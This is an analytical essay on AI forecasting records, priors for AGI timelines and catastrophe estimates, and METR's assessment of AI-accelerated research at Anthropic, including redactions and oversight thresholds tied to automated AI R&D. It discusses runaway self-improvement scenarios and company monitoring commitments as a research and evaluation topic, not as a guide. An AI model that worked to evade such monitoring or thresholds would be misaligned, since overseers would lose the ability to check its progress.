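In August the forecast dates hardly changed. Kokotajlo became a little more confident because three extrapolations to an automated coder, based on time horizons, revenue and the speed-up AI gives programmers, produced nearly the same answer. This agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because he had guessed the important inputs to all three himself, and the authors admitted that they might have unknowingly favoured their existing views.

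Less than three months later, METR published its findings about Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take these to mean that AI's contribution makes progress there 1.7 times as fast as before. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, on this measure, actual progress is five months ahead of the scenario it had been trailing in August.

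The scenario had AI speeding up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. The 1.7 figure applies to all progress, including the part that comes from added computing power. If half of normal progress comes from computing power and half from software, software research would have to run 2.4 times as fast to speed up overall progress 1.7-fold, which is more than the scenario's 1.9.

The new date rests on several calculations. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI has automated gives late 2027, and its employees' estimates of their own productivity give mid-2028. The team's full model, restricted to runs that show a 1.7-fold speed-up this November, has a median of February 2027. All of these start from what happened inside one company, so they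 could be wrong for the same reason.

The team also gives a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Zvi, who already expected fast progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% in 2026, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If METR is roughly right, people whom critics had accused of exaggeration were too cautious about the development they watched most closely. Whether METR is right is very uncertain, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

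### Claims that progress had hit a wall

Sceptics have made fewer forecasts that anyone can grade. Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, set no date or test score, so it is not precise enough to grade. It was still a poor guide to the next few years, because GPT-4 came out a year later and was much better than its predecessors.

On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, Yann LeCun argued that a model trained only on text, however large, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year, which counts against his prediction even if a correct answer doesn't prove understanding.

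The economist Bryan Caplan, who had a long record of winning public bets, tried ChatGPT on one of his exams in January 2023 and gave it a D. He then bet that no AI would get As on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same exam that March. Caplan deserves credit for setting a clear test and a deadline, but he badly misjudged how fast AI would improve.

The claim that AI progress was hitting a wall looked strongest in late 2024, when press reports described disappointing results from ever larger base models and Marcus declared that diminishing returns were confirmed. Since then, the Epoch index has risen by about 14 points a year, whereas this report defines a plateau as gains of about 7 points a year or less. The narrower claim that enlarging base models had begun to bring smaller gains has held up better, because much of the later progress came from reasoning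 training. Marcus may have been right about base models but wrong about overall progress, much as Cotra was right about computing power but wrong about algorithms.

He did better with short-range predictions. In early 2024 he forecast that by the end of the year there would be seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, price wars, no reliable fix for made-up answers, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. Most of this happened. The GPT-5 forecast was easy, since almost three years had passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the same gap would have put GPT-5 at the end of 2025. A sceptic who predicts every December that AGI won't arrive the next year will also be right many times in a row, but that record is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

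The record of failed plateau forecasts doesn't refute the plateau hypothesis, because progress could still level off later. It does give reason to doubt claims that the latest disappointing model proves the plateau has begun.

### Who was wrong, and in which direction

| Forecasters | Benchmarks and capability | Effects in the world | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Algorithms improved much faster than expected | Not tested | Probably too late |
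| Tournament, 2022 | Too low, superforecasters most of all | No AI result to compare | Open |
| Survey respondents, December 2024 | Somewhat too high | Revenue far too low | Not asked |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Too high for 2025 | Revenue slightly low, valuation and public interest too high | Open |
| AI 2027 authors, August 2026 | Research speed-up far too low, if METR is right | Not yet known | Open |
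| Sceptics who announced a wall | Too low | Better, where they were specific | Mostly gave none |

Forecasts of benchmark progress made before ChatGPT's release were mostly too low, while those made in late 2024 and early 2025 were often too high, at least for the following year. The later forecasters seem to have assumed that a recent burst of progress would continue.

Forecasts of AI's revenue and of its usefulness should be judged separately. Forecasters underestimated how much money AI companies would make, but they have often expected AI to replace people sooner than it has. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still need them. The gap Naam found between *AI 2027* and real tasks is another example.

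Nobody has yet been proved right or wrong about when AGI will arrive. Most published medians have moved earlier since 2020, which shows that forecasters now think their previous dates were too late, but not that the new dates are correct. The AI 2027 forecasts moved both earlier and later within a single year.

Their latest forecast at least has a near deadline, since it concerns whether a superhuman AI researcher will exist by January 2028. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether one does, because the definition depends on which team a company would rather keep. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if the companies or governments slow AI down in 2027, nobody will be able to grade it, as with many other AI forecasts.

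## Where starting probabilities come from

The records of past forecasts show how often claims of a certain kind came true. To turn those records into a prior for the four hypotheses, a reader has to decide what kind of case AI is, and careful people disagree about that. Probability theory doesn't settle the disagreement, because Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that it requires only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another. One reader can start with a 5% chance of a runaway and another with 40% without either making a mathematical mistake.

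### The inside view and the outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a school curriculum. He asked everyone to estimate how long the work would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The expert's own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, but the work took eight years.

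Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who studies business strategy, used this story in 1993 to distinguish two ways of forecasting. A forecaster taking the *inside view* models the case at hand, including its plan, obstacles and progress so far, while one taking the *outside view* ignores most of that and asks how often similar cases have had a given outcome. Cotra's Biological Anchors and the model behind *AI 2027* are inside views. The one-in-three starting point for ten-year forecasts, from Mullins's study, is an outside view.

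The outside view protects against trusting a detailed plan too much. Kahneman's team had an obvious group to compare itself with, other curriculum teams, but AI has several possible *reference classes*, and they lead to different starting probabilities.

### What is AI a case of?

Someone who sees AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer, will favour the slow-effects hypothesis. Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that the personal computer was invaluable for most jobs about 20 years before it was used in most of them. Electric motors took about twice as long to transform factories. Alexander estimates that AI will take half as long as the computer, partly because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer makers' revenue did at the same stage. That adjustment is an inside view, and it moves him from the slow-effects hypothesis to the edge of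 the fast-effects one.

The history of failed promises about AI favours a plateau. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a person can do. Funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after programs built from hand-written rules had disappointed their buyers. But dismissals of AI have failed too. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of having found further progress implausible at every generation of models since GPT-2 in 2019. The letter is a polemic and hardly a neutral summary of Pinker's views, but other predictions that progress would stall have also done badly. Counting only the failed promises, or only the failed dismissals, largely determines a forecaster's answer in advance.

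The reference class of industrial revolutions favours the fast-effects hypothesis. World output took many centuries to double when most people farmed, but only about twenty years in the late twentieth century. A third jump of that kind would transform the economy very quickly. But the class has only two members, the rise of farming and the rise of industry, and both took generations. Someone who focuses on how long they took rather than how much they changed would again expect slow effects.

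The runaway hypothesis gets most of its support from the idea that AI is a new kind of mind. The only precedent is our own species, which used its intelligence to invent writing, science and computers, which made further inventions easier, but we can't calculate a frequency from one case. Games offer a little more data, since Alexander notes that AI took only a few years to go from beating professionals to beating everyone in chess and Go. This suggests that human ability isn't a natural limit, but it doesn't suggest that AI research will keep speeding up.

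Most people give some weight to each class. The first four rows of the table give invented probabilities for what each class implies. The last two rows give weighted averages of these for two readers, a sceptic and a believer, who both accept all of the invented numbers. The sceptic puts 40% of the weight on general-purpose technologies, 40% on failed promises and 10% on each of the other two. The believer puts 40% on new minds and 20% on each of the other three.

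| | Plateau | Slow effects | Fast effects | Runaway | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 20% | 50% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Failed promises of AI | 65% | 15% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Industrial revolutions | 10% | 25% | 45% | 10% | 10% |
| A new kind of mind | 10% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| *Sceptic's prior* | 36% | 29% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| *Believer's prior* | 23% | 20% | 23% | 24% | 10% |

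The two readers agree on the facts of every precedent, but their starting probabilities for a runaway differ by a factor of 2.4 because they disagree about which precedents resemble AI. More facts about electricity or chess wouldn't bring their estimates closer.

### Counting the years without AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, tried to make such choices explicit for one event, the arrival of AGI. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began in earnest with a workshop at Dartmouth College. Since then, this person has learned only how much effort has gone into the field and that AGI hasn't arrived.

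The simplest version treats each year as an attempt with a fixed but unknown chance of success. If *p* is the chance given to the first year, then after *n* failed years

chance of success next year = 1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

A *p* of 1 in 100 works as if the observer had already seen one success in a hundred tries. Seventy failures, for 1957 to 2026, make it one in 170. The chance of failing in all of the next ten years is then

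169/170 × 170/171 × … × 178/179 = 169/179

because everything in between cancels. That is 94.4%, which leaves a 5.6% chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036.

| Chance given to the first year | Years until an even chance, as seen from 1956 | Chance for 2027 | Chance for 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 in 72 | 12% |
| 1 in 50 | 49 | 1 in 120 | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 1 in 170 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 299 | 1 in 370 | 2.6% |
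| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 1 in 1,070 | 0.9% |

The first row uses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for events about which we know nothing. It would have given the Dartmouth researchers in 1956 an absurd 91% chance of achieving AGI within ten years. After seventy years without AGI, the same rule gives a 12% chance for the next ten. Those seventy years hardly change the last row, because someone who expected AGI to take a thousand years learns little from seventy without it. A very low figure for the next decade therefore reflects a pessimistic starting assumption in 1956 much more than the failures since.

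Davidson chose *p* using his own reference classes. He thought the most informative one was ambitious but feasible technologies that an established scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, equivalent to a *p* of 1 in 76 in the formula. But a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, and he took 1 in 300 as a conservative value. The frequency of transformative inventions gave him an upper limit of 1 in 130, and famous mathematical conjectures gave about 1 in 170. He considered all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 in the middle. One of his reviewers suggested ancient ambitions as another class, including immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon, of which only flying to the moon has happened.

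### What the count leaves out

The hermit of 1956 doesn't know what AI can do, so his estimate only falls as years pass without AGI. With a *p* of 1 in 100, the formula gives a 1 in 130 chance of AGI in 1987 and a 1 in 170 chance in 2027, even though computers could barely recognise handwriting in 1987. In 2021 Davidson thought that leaving out AI's capabilities made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. As of December 2026, leaving them out more likely makes the figures too low.

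The starting probability also depends on what counts as an attempt to build AGI. Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the total work AI researchers have ever done, instead of each year. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole, so attempts came faster than in a typical field. This doubled his central estimate of the probability, as of 2020, of AGI by 2036, from 4% to 8%. Counting increases in the computing power used to train the largest model raised it to 15%, partly because he gave half the weight to starting the count later, when enough computing power to run a human brain became affordable. He averaged several versions and arrived at 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

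We can roughly update the computing version. On Davidson's figures, about 59 doublings separate a dollar's worth of computing in 1956 from the computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Growth of four- to fivefold a year since then adds about 13, and ten more years at that pace would add 22. If we assign each doubling the chance we previously assigned each year, a *p* of 1 in 100 gives 11% for 2027–2036, and 1 in 300 gives 5.6%. Both are about twice the figures from counting years. But 22 doublings means four million times as much computing, which may be impossible to pay for or power.

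A commenter on a LessWrong summary, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, called the method useless because nothing in AI research corresponds to a clear first attempt. Davidson agrees that the attempts are a fiction, but argues that other reasonable ways of spreading probability over the years give similar answers if one chooses their inputs in the same way. This is a good defence of the formula, but the inputs are still guesses.

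Davidson's result isn't a prior for any of the four hypotheses either, because AGI could arrive under steady growth and its effects could still take decades. The method is most useful as a check on the claim that AGI by 2036 is too far-fetched to consider. Someone who starts with a probability below 1% for AGI by 2036 has to believe that in 1956 it was reasonable to expect AGI to take many centuries of work.

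### Feelings dressed up as numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, object to a more extreme use of such probabilities. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argued that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are guesses that look like measurements. They reissued the essay in October 2026, after an Anthropic researcher's estimate of more than 10% within a decade drew wide attention.

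They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use a reference class, as an insurer does with the accident records of similar drivers. Extinction by AI has no such class, and they think past extinctions of animals or the Industrial Revolution are no guide to whether people would lose control of a superintelligent machine. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they can estimate the risk because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls with size. Nobody has an equivalent theory of AI.

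The remaining source is personal judgement, backed by a record of good forecasts. Participants in the 2022 tournament spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. An expert at the 75th percentile gave 12%, at least a hundred times the estimate of a superforecaster at the 25th percentile.

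Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster's track record can't show who is right about very rare events. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good except that they never give a probability below 1%. They estimate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts on one common scoring rule and about a trillion on the Brier score.

Those totals are so large because the two forecasters predict different events, so luck affects their scores more than the difference in skill does. If both predicted the same events, about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough under either rule. Only about a thousand of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, and the rest wouldn't matter. A tournament devoted to rare events could identify a forecaster who habitually overestimates their probability. But it couldn't show that skill at forecasting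 rare floods or bank failures carries over to forecasting extinction, so that part of the objection remains valid.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to fewer forecasts than critics sometimes assume. In the preface to the reissue, they write that numerical forecasts are generally good and that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build up a track record. Most of the evidence for or against the four hypotheses concerns such milestones and effects, so their objection applies far more to the chance of catastrophe than to the chance of a plateau.

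### What happens without a number

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities for unique events are useful to policymakers. The best argument for using them is that a decision implies a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion. Its expected benefit equals its cost when the chance of the disaster is 1%. A government that agrees with these figures but rejects the precaution as too expensive is acting as if the chance is below 1%.

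Critics of such numbers tend to have their own views of the risk. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says predictions vary so much "because we are clueless". She also writes that the superforecasters, whose estimates are very low, are probably closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments against restricting AI development and say that restrictions would probably increase the danger. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could know this if the risk is so uncertain.

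They can answer part of this. They put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. Another reader raised a more serious difficulty for both sides. A policymaker needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, and AI has no clear baseline because companies already try to make their systems controllable to sell them. In the example above, the "tenth" may be harder to estimate than the 1%.

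The second reply is that a wide range can still rule out some actions. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which researchers at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1%, 10% and 25%. Anyone who accepts 1% to 25% as the plausible range should take a precaution that is worthwhile at 1% and reject one that is worthwhile only above 30%. The range doesn't settle whether to take a precaution that is worthwhile only at 5% or more. A doctoral researcher quoted by Marcus recommends first finding the threshold at which a decision would change.

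This works only for people who accept the range. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is below the first threshold, so they would reject even the cheap precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no survey can settle that dispute and that a government shouldn't present survey results as measured risk. But their argument supports wide ranges and modest claims, not the low figure their policy advice seems to depend on.

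A project described in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) may supply some of the missing evidence. The project, which involves Philip Tetlock, has AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused losses of many sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The smaller losses will show whether the forecasts are any good. The forecasters put the chance of the largest loss at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The approach resembles the one for asteroids, but large and small asteroids obey the same physics, whereas a fraud committed with a chatbot may reveal little about an AI that seizes control of a country.

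### Three tests for a prior

A prior should leave room for surprise. A prior of zero is worse than a low one because no evidence can raise it. Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and 75% by 2045, and he keeps part of the remaining quarter for the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". The last column in the table of reference classes also leaves room for surprise.

The method should also give sensible answers for other technologies. A commenter on Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* proposed trying it on mind reading, greatly extended lifespans and accurate ten-year forecasting. Another candidate is fusion power, which people have seriously pursued for about 75 years. With a *p* of 1 in 100, the method gives fusion a 5.4% chance of success in the next ten years. Ten such goals would together produce about one success every two decades,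 which seems believable. By contrast, a rule that people will never build a machine they have long failed to build would have ruled out the aeroplane in 1902.

The hardest test of a prior is whether someone chose it after seeing the result it gave. Davidson admits that he sometimes adjusted his inputs until the resulting date looked reasonable, so his figures partly restate his intuitions about AGI. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s why*, a forum post from August 2026, shows how much such choices matter. Its author's estimate had risen sharply within a year, mostly because he had abandoned a method that he now thought had lowered it more than tenfold, and only modestly because of new evidence about AI. That change of method is a better guide to the uncertainty than the two decimal places in the title, which come from the arithmetic.

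A reader can run this test by writing down the reference classes and their weights before calculating anything, then repeating the calculation with an opponent's weights. In the table, the believer's probability of a runaway falls from 24% to 10% under the sceptic's weights. If an argument works only at 24%, it depends on the choice of precedents, and the believer should defend that choice openly.

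## How much to trust people and evidence inside AI companies

Much of the evidence about the speed of AI research comes from the people who do it. They can use models that the public won't see for months. They also chose this work, often own shares in their company, and mostly talk to colleagues who made the same choice. A reader with a prior for the runaway hypothesis has to decide how much to adjust it based on this testimony.

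### What insiders can see

Early access to new models can change the apparent trend in AI progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released its Haiku 5.5 model, it estimated that its progress had become 1.7 times as fast. METR's figure in November was 1.9, because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Zvi notes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at its old pace, but the internal models make that much harder to argue.

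Insiders also know which ideas failed, how long experiments wait for chips, and who came up with the improvements that worked. This information matters a lot for deciding whether AI or something else is speeding up the research, and benchmark scores don't include it.

### What closeness distorts

Suppose one AI researcher in ten expects a runaway, and people who expect one are nine times as likely as others to join a leading AI company. Half of the company's staff will then have expected a runaway before they saw any internal data. An outsider would therefore learn nothing about what is happening inside the company from a poll in which half of the staff predict a runaway. An outsider would learn more from how many people changed their minds after they joined, and in which direction.

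Money can also sway honest people, who find it easier to believe in a product when their savings depend on it. Anthropic went public in November 2026, in what KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* had said could be the largest initial public offering ever.

Money can also keep people quiet. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or else lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Kokotajlo, who left that year, had refused to sign although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. His refusal is very good evidence that he meant what he said about AI, but not that the dates he forecast were right.

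Shared social circles are harder to notice. The day after METR published its report, Ajeya Cotra, who made the Biological Anchors forecast and now works at METR, explained its implications in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). In a note at the top, she thanks Greenblatt for help with the modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. All four are serious forecasters, but alarmed reactions from each of them would mostly reflect one conversation about one report rather than four independent judgments.

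Finally, people tend to judge AI by their own work. AI researchers write a lot of code, which is the work AI does best. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Someone who sees this speedup every day can easily overestimate how soon AI will speed up work elsewhere, such as in a hospital.

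### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its assessment, METR tried to get inside access without an insider's incentives. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and occupied the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and records of who contributed to which advances.

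METR received more than it expected, but Anthropic turned down a few of its requests. METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, who collected much of the data and helped analyse it. METR calls its pipeline of information "relatively narrow" in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR never asked to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true multiple of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

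That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, but METR doesn't know which.

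METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. A 1.9-fold acceleration adds 0.9 times the old pace, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Everything else alone would make it about 1.2 times as fast. With METR's low figure of 1.3, AI's help alone would make progress only 1.24 times as fast.

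The report's other conclusions are similarly uncertain. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. METR's team disagreed internally, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR thinks it could be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates rose again recently, or overestimating it, because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

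METR has interests of its own. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before this period and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also admits that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions. But it had expected diminishing returns to make a large acceleration unlikely, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints the report in German. METR deserves somewhat more trust for reaching a conclusion it didn't expect than it would for confirming what it already believed.

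### What Anthropic kept back

METR gave Anthropic a report of about a hundred pages. Anthropic could delete any non-public information without METR's consent, and it deleted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public can't see METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several key intermediate measurements, or the details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose only that material had been deleted and whether its findings depended on it.

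Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the deletions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

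The reason is believable, since a list of what works would be valuable to any competitor. But a company with weak evidence could give the same reason, so it doesn't make the 80% figure more or less credible. Zvi thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. METR does call the hidden evidence more informative, but it adds that much of it can plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers are sure how to put it together.

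A different kind of deletion is harder to defend. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

Anthropic's August risk report shows what can go wrong when outsiders see only the public version. The company had set a warning threshold at roughly the point where AI's help lets it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, by that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all AI development inside the company. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely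 to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is below 2. It was also misleading, because it presented a close call as a clear "no" when a "yes" would have created burdensome obligations.

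By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it had already done so. McCandlish promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stands against the threshold. That analysis would be most useful if it restored some of the measurements missing from METR's report, since another overall figure would add little.

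### Other explanations for the speed-up

The best rival explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reasoning training doubled the pace of progress at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic only in late 2025. The change at Anthropic is visible in the ordinary Epoch index, without any internal models. If AI's help had caused a second acceleration on top of the one from reasoning training, the leading models should now be improving at about four times the original pace, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once.

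Rodriguez gives the usual reply, that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started Anthropic's speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. This answers people who credit a one-off gain, but it doesn't answer nostalgebraist. Epoch AI's comparison of trends showed that reasoning training had already raised the growth rate and kept it high, and AI agents were of little use to researchers at the time.

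The timing is a weakness in the catching-up explanation, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about eight months before its progress sped up. Nostalgebraist would have to say that the company adopted the method early but scaled it up late, which is possible. METR itself thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the speedup of late 2025. It disagrees with nostalgebraist mainly about what has kept the pace high in 2026, and Anthropic deleted the evidence on that question. If Anthropic's pace rises well above twice its old rate in 2027 without a new training method, catching up will no longer explain it.

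More spending could also explain the speed-up. METR's firm statement covers only computing power for training, so staff, data and perhaps chips for experiments could have contributed. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. The company could afford to hire, since Todd reports that its revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026. But a company that was already growing fast needs its inputs to grow *faster* than before to speed up progress, and new staff take time to become useful. METR had the headcount figures and still attributed most of the speed-up to AI, though outsiders can't check how it divided the credit.

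The size of the acceleration also depends on how one fits the trend lines. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's chart in several ways. One version, which left out the mid-sized Sonnet models, fitted the data quite well with a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. This is an amateur's fit to a few points, but it lowers the estimate of the lasting part of the speed-up by about 30%, from 0.9 to 0.63.

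The index measures well-specified tasks, mostly ones that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works well on those. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. AI would have to take over such work for a runaway to continue without people. So even if METR is right about both the speed-up and its cause, a doubled pace on checkable tasks is weaker evidence for the runaway hypothesis than for faster progress in programming.

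### Feeling twelve times as productive

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October 2026, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very weak evidence.

One very high answer can pull an average like this well above what most people reported. If nine people say 5 and one enthusiast says 75, the average is 12. wunan, a LessWrong user, pointed out a similar but smaller gap in an earlier Anthropic survey of heavy users, where the median gain was 2 and the mean was above 3.

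METR has tested whether people can judge such gains. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes its 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks for which they could use AI had taken 19% longer.

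The developers thought AI reduced the time they needed by 20%, which would have made them 1.25 times as productive. They actually needed 19% more time, which made them 0.84 times as productive, so they overestimated their productivity with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their estimate of 12 would become 8. But the models, the people and the kind of work were all different, so there is no good reason to expect the same factor, and the trial can't be used to work out how much to lower the estimate. It does show that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

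METR (2026) later collected new data on software developers. Those from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). These figures probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for that reason. The tasks where AI helps most were therefore the most likely to be missing, and METR decided to redesign the experiment.

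So neither method works well any more. Surveys pick up enthusiasm, and experiments lose the people and tasks that would gain most from AI. An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity in April 2026. AI lets people do work they would otherwise have skipped, which can explain part of the gap. A researcher who produces four times as much may feel four times as productive, even if most of that output has little value.

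A reader who distrusts the figure of 12 should be equally wary of surveys with reassuring results, because weak surveys can mislead in either direction. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion based on other evidence.

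### Does a doubled pace imply a tenfold gain?

Cotra argues that METR's result requires a gain of roughly 12. Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If better algorithms supplied half of the old growth and compute growth hasn't sped up, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double, because ½ × 3 + ½ = 2. If they supplied two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for doubts about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

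She then assumes that finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, so the pace is proportional to √(labour × computing power). With computing power unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour every month. This brings her estimate of the labour needed to about 10 times the original amount.

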